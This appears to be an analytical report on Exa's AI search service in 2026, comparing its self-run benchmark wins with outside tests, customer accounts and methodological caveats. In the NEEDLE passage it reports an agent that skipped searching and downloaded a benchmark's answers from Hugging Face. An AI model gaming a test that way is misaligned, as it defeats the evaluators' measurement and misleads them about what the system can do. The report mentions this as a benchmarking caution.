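- 1.27 billion product listings with prices and availability
- over 500 million research papers, with profiles of researchers and their organisations
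- 3.2 million podcast episodes from 119,000 shows, with full transcripts
- schedules for about 37 million flights, with live changes

Such data suits questions that web pages answer poorly. An assistant that recommends a restaurant needs to know whether it is open on Friday at seven, and an old review can't confirm that. The latest release on Releasebot's list, dated 23 November, covers flights. For these, Exa fills a fixed template directly from the data without using a language model, so no model can invent a gate number, though the airline's data may still be wrong.

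Exa tested some of these collections itself. On 400 queries about places, Fast's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 51% higher than Perplexity's and 140% higher than Parallel's. On 250 podcasts, Exa included the newest episode in its first five results 98.4% of the time. As with people search, a specialised collection should beat general web search at its own task, so these results are weak evidence of how good the new embedding model is.

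Snapshot, a research preview from September, searches the web as it was on a chosen date. It uses stored versions of pages from two decades. Exa was founded in 2021, so it must have obtained the older versions from other archives. Snapshot lets a developer test a forecasting agent on a past event without showing it pages written afterwards. But Snapshot can't remove what the agent's language model learned in training. A model trained in 2026 may have learned who won an election in 2024, even if every page the agent finds is from 2023.

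### Eight benchmarks

In October, Exa compared version 3.0 with Perplexity, Brave and Parallel on eight benchmarks and came first on all of them. According to Sutter, the same agent used each search engine in turn. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and could search up to 25 times per question, with ten results each time. Exa used Auto for its own entry. For each competitor, it chose the highest-scoring of the services that run a single search per request.

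This is a better design than comparing finished products, because the language model is the same throughout. The size of Exa's lead varies a lot, though:

| Benchmark | Made by | Exa's lead |
|---|---|---|
| WebCode | Exa | 5.6 points over Perplexity |
| ATLAS | Exa | 4.8 points over Perplexity (42.0% against 37.2%) |
| DeepSearchQA | Google DeepMind | under 1.5 points over the runner-up |
| WideSearch | ByteDance | under 1.5 points over the runner-up |
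| BrowseComp | OpenAI | 0.3 points over Perplexity (91.8% against 91.5%) |

Exa's clearest leads are on the two tests it built itself. Its 0.3-point lead on BrowseComp, where each question asks for one well-hidden fact, is effectively a tie. If Exa used all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, that lead is about four questions, and chance could easily produce a gap several times as large. The two engines were also close in August, when OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, measured them 0.7 points apart with one round of search and an older version of Exa.

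With 25 searches per question, a good agent may eventually find the fact with any decent engine. Accuracy then understates the difference between engines, and the number of searches needed would be a better measure. Results are more likely to be incomplete on WideSearch, which has 200 tasks that ask for whole tables of facts. According to OpenRouter, its strictest scoring counts a task only if every cell is right. Exa's lead was small on WideSearch too.

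Exa's European tests give a rough idea of how much such scores vary. With the same models and a copy of the same index, Auto's ATLAS score differed by 2.8 points between the two regions. The leads of under 1.5 points are well within that range, while the 4.8-point lead on ATLAS is outside it. (Auto's US score was also 7.7 points higher in November than in October. Exa doesn't explain the increase, which may come from a different agent or measure, so scores from the two dates aren't comparable.)

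### ATLAS

The value of the ATLAS result depends on how Exa built the test. Exa introduced ATLAS on 8 October. It consists of 547 tasks in which an agent must find everything of a certain kind and fill in details about each item. For example, the agent might have to find every company that recycles batteries in Europe, along with each one's founders and funding.

Completeness is hard to grade because someone has to know the full list of answers. Human researchers can compile it, but this is slow, and the answers may soon end up in new models' training data. A language model can instead check each answer against its source, but this doesn't reveal which answers are missing. Exa had AI agents compile the lists, and Releasebot reprints Exa's account of the process.

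Two agents, one using ChatGPT and the other Claude, searched independently for every entry that fitted a task. They received results from Exa, Brave and Perplexity without knowing which engine had supplied them. A third system then checked each entry using a search index other than those three. Exa kept a column of details only if a model couldn't fill it in from memory, no single page contained all of it, and the values came from pages other than those used to identify the entries. About one in five proposed columns met all three conditions.

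Exa next ran twelve research systems on every task and treated each disagreement with the answer key as a possible error. Judge models from two families investigated each disagreement without knowing which system had given the answer, and changed the key only if both agreed. If they couldn't settle a point, Exa left it ungraded. A typical task took eight hours of agents' work and 1,200 searches. Grading one system on the whole benchmark costs only 24 cents, because it mostly consists of comparing tables.

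These precautions avoid much of the bias in WebCode, where Exa's own Deep service had found or verified the answers. The topics are realistic, but they still favour Exa. They come from the subjects its customers search for most, and the Exa 3.0 announcement describes an index that "grows around what our customers search for". Topics drawn from a competitor's customers might produce a different winner.

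The key can also omit entries that all the systems missed, which would make every agent's results look more complete than they are. Exa audited a sample of the key and estimated that fewer than 1% of values were wrong, but this kind of audit can't count missing entries. In October the company was still running a blind human audit and planned to release the benchmark.

Despite these limits, the results suggest that the best agents are more accurate than thorough. More than 90% of what they found was correct, but they missed a third or more of the possible entries. In Exa's example, an agent searching for sales leads finds 412 of 743 suitable companies. If 4.3% of the missing 331 would have signed contracts worth $85,000 a year, the omission costs about $1.2 million a year. A user who checks the 412 results will find few mistakes and may never notice that companies are missing.

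### Agents that keep searching

Exa sells its own agent for such lists, Exa Agent, which it launched on 16 June. A developer gives it a request in ordinary language, a level of effort and, optionally, a template for the answer or an existing list to extend. In September Exa added the highest level, Agent Ultra, which divides a task among many agents that work at the same time. A run can last from five minutes to three hours, and its cost is capped at $20 unless the developer changes the limit. The developer can also stop a run early and keep what it has found.

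On ATLAS, Ultra got every detail right for about two-thirds of the entries, compared with a little under half for Claude Opus 5.5, the best general-purpose model in the test. No agent that cost less than $1 per task got more than half of the entries fully right. Some of Exa's other comparisons are harder to interpret. On Exa's own test of finding companies, Ultra scored 1,579% higher than Opus 5.5, or nearly 17 times as high. A gap that large suggests Opus stopped after a short list, perhaps because nothing in its setup made it continue. On WANDR, an outside benchmark for long lists, Ultra led Opus by 12.6% at half the cost per task, but Exa used its own tool for fetching pages and replaced the model that grades the answers.

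Two older products also became cheaper in the autumn. Websets, which builds lists from a description, now costs about half as much per match on average, but the saving depends on the task. Releasebot reprints an example in which Exa had to review over 6,000 candidates to find 19 climate startups whose founders had recently published a paper, and the price per match barely changed. Monitors, which repeats a search on a schedule and reports only new results, fell from $15 to $2 per thousand runs.

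The second price cut is directly relevant to Bryk's forecast of a thousand times as many searches as Google handles. Monitors can run as often as once an hour. At that rate, checking a million companies for news costs about $17.5 million a year, compared with $61 million for ordinary searches. That is still too much for most businesses, but a bank or an investor could check the same companies once a day for $730,000 a year.

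## July to December 2026: what outside tests and customers report

Exa 3.0 came first on all eight benchmarks that Exa ran in October. In tests that other organisations ran between August and November, Exa usually finished near the top, but another company's search took first place. Most of those tests used the version before 3.0.

### Why the scores disagree

The same search engine can get very different scores on the same benchmark. Parallel's *Which AI search API has the best recall and accuracy?* (2026) gives results for Exa on BrowseComp. So does Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models. With Exa's own figure, that makes four scores in three months:

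| Tester | Month | Model that searched with Exa | Exa's BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | September | GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% |
| Parallel | September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% |
| Artificial Analysis | August | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74% |
| Exa | October | GPT-6 Luna | 91.8% |

In Parallel's tests, a stronger model raised Exa's score by 34 points, while the best and worst of the four search services were only eight points apart with that model. Scores are comparable only within one test. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Artificial Analysis got twice Parallel's score, even though it used a hard selection of 200 questions. Its agents probably searched for longer, since they cost about 13 cents per task across all its benchmarks, while Parallel's cost 5 cents per BrowseComp question.

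A search provider's score also depends on which of its services is tested. Brave scored 65 out of 100 when Artificial Analysis first published its index. It scored 75 with a different service, which returns text meant for language models. That ten-point difference is as large as the gap between first and last place at launch.

Some correct answers don't come from the search engine. *NEEDLE*, by Gusev, Petri and Styskin, describes an agent that skipped searching and downloaded a benchmark's answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. Another model named the correct album in its reasoning before it ran any searches.

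Equal accuracy can also hide differences that matter to a user who checks sources. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compared Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl on the same morning with the same tool for opening pages, varying only the search service. As its title indicates, the services led to similar accuracy but supplied different evidence.

### Every seller has a test it wins

In Parallel's September tests with the stronger model, its Advanced service beat Exa's Auto on all three benchmarks, by 97% to 91% on short factual questions, 74% to 70% on BrowseComp and 57.6 to 55.9 on WideSearch. Perplexity tied with Parallel on BrowseComp. With the cheaper model, Exa beat Parallel's Fast service on WideSearch by 53.0 to 45.5, but Fast costs a seventh as much per search.

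Linkup, another search company, scores highest in its own tests of searches for information about people and companies. In one test, its search caught 74% of people's job changes, compared with 14% for Exa and 11% for Parallel. Exa can still lead its own people benchmark because finding someone's profile is a different task from detecting a job change. Exa's weekly updates cover only a small part of its people index, so it could easily miss a recent job change.

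Keenable launched in August 2026 with $26 million in funding and an index of over 100 billion documents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Agentic web search infrastructure startup Keenable raises $26M* (2026). Gusev and colleagues built Keenable's NEEDLE benchmark to avoid leaked and memorised answers. It draws new queries every hour or day from news feeds, company filings, research papers and court opinions, and adds queries with rare words from the logs of AI agents. A language model scores the results. For each query, the benchmark combines the best results from all engines into an ideal list, and reports each engine's score as a share of the ideal list's score.

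Over seven days, Keenable scored 75%, Exa 74%, Perplexity 59% and a service that resells Google's results 53%. Keenable chose the queries, so its one-point lead over Exa means little. Exa's 21-point lead over Google's results is more persuasive, because Keenable had no reason to design a test that favors Exa. But the measure doesn't count good pages that every engine missed, and it doesn't test whether an agent would have answered correctly.

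### Finance and law

The *Vals Web Search Index* (2026), from the independent benchmarking company Vals AI, tests search on 450 questions for financial analysts and 208 legal research tasks. Vals removed the specialised tools that originally came with the tasks, such as one for searching US company filings, so that agents had to find everything through web search. It compared Exa with the search tool that each model's maker provides.

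The grading is strict. A finance answer can earn partial credit, but one mistake in a crucial fact or number reduces its score to zero. A legal answer counts only if it satisfies every item on an expert's checklist, which averages 9.5 items. An agent that got each item right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 37% of such tasks, so an agent can score low even if its answers are mostly right.

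The first figure in each pair is for built-in search and the second for Exa:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.04% / 41.36% | $0.50 / $1.18 | 250 s / 197 s |
| Grok 4.5 | 35.54% / 38.75% | $0.99 / $0.58 | 137 s / 101 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.94% / 48.45% | $4.37 / $3.48 | 742 s / 352 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.58% / 45.24% | $0.95 / $18.97 | 329 s / 531 s |

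All four models scored higher with Exa, by an average of 2.7 points. The improvement came from finance, where Vals estimates a gain of 6.5 points with a standard error of 1.0, which is far too large to be due to chance. The biggest gains were in market analysis, from 36% to 54%, and earnings analysis, from 59% to 73%. Financial modelling didn't improve. In law, Vals found no difference, but its estimate is imprecise enough that Exa could have raised or lowered scores by a few points.

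Gemini gained the most, and its built-in search comes from Google, the company Exa set out to beat. But Vals compared complete tools, which can differ in how much text they return as well as in which pages they find, so the result doesn't show that Exa has a better index or ranking than Google.

In the last row of the table, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 20 times as much with Exa as with its own search, because it made hundreds of searches before answering in a few tasks, and more than 1,000 in a handful. Most of the cost was for the model's tokens, not Exa's fees. A developer who looks only at the price per search could miss this, and would do well to cap the number of searches.

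Keenable's search leads the index, though Vals has tested it only with GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 49.08% with Keenable, 3.8 points more than with Exa, at less than half the cost. The standard errors Vals gives for each type of question suggest that both scores are uncertain by roughly two points, so Keenable's lead over Exa could be chance. Claude Fable 5 with Exa came second overall at 48.45% and cost $3.48 per task, compared with $8.84 for GPT-5.6 Sol with Keenable.

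Vals updated the page on 21 October, two days after Exa 3.0 came out. Vals used GPT-5.6 models, although Exa was already testing with GPT-6, so the Exa scores almost certainly come from the older version of Exa.

### One model, many search engines

The Artificial Analysis Search Index compares search companies. Each service works with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which can search and open pages for up to 25 turns. The index averages the model's scores on three sets of questions: 900 research questions from DeepSearchQA, 200 questions from BrowseComp and 600 private factual questions. Artificial Analysis removes known leaks of the answers from the text given to the model. GPT-5.6 Luna also grades the answers, so any systematic mistakes it makes in grading apply to every search engine. Without search, the model scores 33.

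At the launch on 18 August, Parallel's Advanced service scored 75 and Exa's Auto scored 74. Each index score is uncertain by a little over one point because of chance in the choice of questions, so this was a tie. The next day, Parallel announced that it had "ranked #1 on every dimension", although Artificial Analysis had found that tasks took the least time with Keenable.

Perplexity then joined the index with a score of 80, and it still led Exa by six points in Artificial Analysis's table of 22 September. Exa was within three points of Perplexity on two of the benchmarks, but on BrowseComp Perplexity scored 87% and Exa 74%. A month later, the two engines scored almost the same on BrowseComp in Exa's own test of version 3.0. Exa 3.0 may have closed the gap, or the newer model in Exa's test may have been good enough to find the answers with either engine.

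Artificial Analysis also measured average search times of 2.1 seconds for Auto and 0.9 seconds for Fast, roughly twice what Exa advertised. Exa quotes medians, which a few very slow searches don't affect, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. But an agent that makes many searches still has to wait for the slow ones.

Fast also cost more than Auto, at 16 cents per task against 13, even though both have the same list price. With Fast, the model ran 11.2 searches per task instead of 9.4 and processed nearly a third more tokens. It still finished sooner, in 21 seconds instead of 26, but scored only 68.

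By late November, Artificial Analysis was testing Exa's Lite and Auto with dynamic highlights, so its index covered the services Exa sells with version 3.0. Parallel reported on 22 November that its Advanced service ranked first among 26 products with a score of 83, so Exa scored no higher than that. On 27 November the top score in the index was 86. Keenable advertises that its version 1.0 has reached first place, so the 86 is probably Keenable's. If so, Exa 3.0 was at least three points behind the leader.

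### News, and other tests from the autumn

Exa did worst in a test of news search by OpenBenchmarks, which compares search services and other AI tools. The test has 300 private questions. One language model extracts an answer from the search results and another judges it. Hugging Face hosts a page for each service, including Hugging Face's *Exa (type=instant)* and Hugging Face's *Linkup (depth=fast · outputType=searchResults)*. The pages for Firecrawl and for Parallel's Fast and Turbo services complete this comparison:

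| Service | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linkup Fast | 96.7% | $5.17 |
| Firecrawl | 95.3% | $5.24 |
| Parallel Fast | 86.0% | $1.16 |
| Exa Instant | 80.0% | $7.17 |
| Parallel Turbo | 71.3% | $1.40 |

Linkup answered 50 more questions correctly than Exa's Instant service, a gap too large to be due to chance. But Instant is now a legacy service, and Auto should do better on news because it can fetch fresh pages. The result is a good reason not to use Instant for news, but it is weak evidence of how Exa 3.0 would perform.

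Parallel's article describes two further comparisons. In November the research firm AIMultiple gave 120 questions to an agent with 24 different search configurations. Parallel Advanced answered 87.0% correctly and Exa Fast came second with 82.6%, a difference of about five questions that could easily be chance. Exa's Lite runs the same search as Fast, so Fast's score may already reflect version 3.0. On an OpenBenchmarks test of finding companies, Parallel's Basic service beat Exa Deep by about one point when agents could only search, but Exa Deep came first when they could also open pages.

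Academic researchers have also started to use Exa in their benchmarks. *HyperBrowseComp* (October 2026) tests models in several languages and under three settings: no search, built-in search and Exa. Its agents can open whole pages only in the Exa setting, so any advantage for Exa could come from reading the pages rather than from finding better ones.

### What buyers say

Buyers also consider support and contracts, which benchmarks don't measure. Ecosia shows AI summaries from Exa above some of its ordinary results. Its engineering manager told Sacra that Exa, Parallel and Tavily offered about the same quality. Ecosia chose Exa because the price was good and Exa's engineers fixed bugs and reduced delays for it. The manager said Parallel forgot a scheduled meeting and wouldn't adapt its product. Ecosia's contracts with Google and Microsoft, rather than the quality of their results, ruled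 out those two companies.

Ecosia found that new users who saw the summaries were 5% to 10% more likely to return within a week in some markets, and 3% to 5% more likely within a month. The comparison group saw no summaries, so this is evidence for AI summaries but not for Exa in particular. Another supplier might have worked just as well, and Ecosia designed its software so that it could switch fairly quickly.

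The manager had compared suppliers about a year before the interview. The dates are doubtful because the manager said Ecosia began working with Exa in February 2023, six months before the API's general release.

Asplund, in *Ex-employee at Exa on building search infrastructure for AI data pipelines*, interviewed a user who runs 5,000 searches a day to find new articles about programming. The user said about 80% of the results pass a language model's relevance check, but added, "I haven't looked into the data yet". The figure is a guess by a former engineering lead at Exa, and the searches are easy ones, such as a request for the best articles for beginners on React, a popular programming library. Even an exact figure would measure only precision, since nobody knows how many good articles the searches missed.

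The same user said other search services could handle perhaps half of the searches, but the rest needed Exa's matching by meaning and its long result lists, which can run to about 10,000 results per query. The user found Parallel slightly better at summarising people's opinions of a product, and reported that Exa sometimes returned only part of a page's text or wrongly gave 1 January as the publication date. These complaints deserve more weight than the 80% because a former employee has little reason to invent them.

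Firefox is the best-known customer of the three. Exa announced on 17 August that it supplies search for the browser's AI features on desktop computers and iPhones. According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, the deal followed evaluations of Exa's speed, safety, privacy and handling of different languages. Exa keeps none of the queries. A browser maker has a lot to lose from slow or unsafe results, so the choice is good evidence that Exa meets a high standard for speed and safety. It doesn't show that Exa finds better pages than its competitors, because the announcement gives no scores for those competitors.

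Other people who have compared the services also see them as close. Seidel, an investor, tested them for *Comparing the AI-native search APIs*, concluded that they all work, and planned to keep Exa as the default. A product manager at the AI company Cohere, quoted in Sacra's *Product manager at Cohere on enterprise AI search infrastructure*, doubted that Exa, Parallel or Tavily could defend itself well if Google entered their market. Such interviews show that some heavy users stay with Exa while believing they could replace it, but they leave out developers who tried Exa and gave up on it, so they can't show how often it disappoints.

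### Has the gap widened?

In May, Exa predicted that its lead over wrappers would grow, but no outside test yet shows it pulling away from its competitors. On the Artificial Analysis index, Exa fell from one point behind the leader in August to six points behind in September, and was probably still behind in November with version 3.0.

Exa has nearly caught up with its rival Parallel in Parallel's own tests. When GPT-5 was new, Parallel reported BrowseComp scores of 58% for itself and 29% for Exa. By September 2026, the scores were 74% and 70%. Improvements to Exa's search may explain part of its gain, but so may better agents, which can get more out of any search engine.

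However, the prediction was about wrappers, and several of the strongest rivals, including Perplexity and Keenable, have their own indexes. The clearest outside comparison with a wrapper is Keenable's, in which Exa scored 74% and resold Google results scored 53%. This supports Exa's claim to be better for the kinds of queries agents send, but the comparison covers a single week, so it can't show whether Exa's lead is growing.

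Parallel could be the most important case. Gusev and colleagues measured how often search engines return the same results and make the same mistakes, and found a 76% overlap between Parallel and Brave. They suspect that engines with so much in common share an index. Parallel says it controls all of its own crawling, indexing and retrieval. If Gusev and colleagues are right, Parallel was relying partly on someone else's index when it tied with Exa in August and ranked above or level with it in November, the opposite of what Exa predicted.
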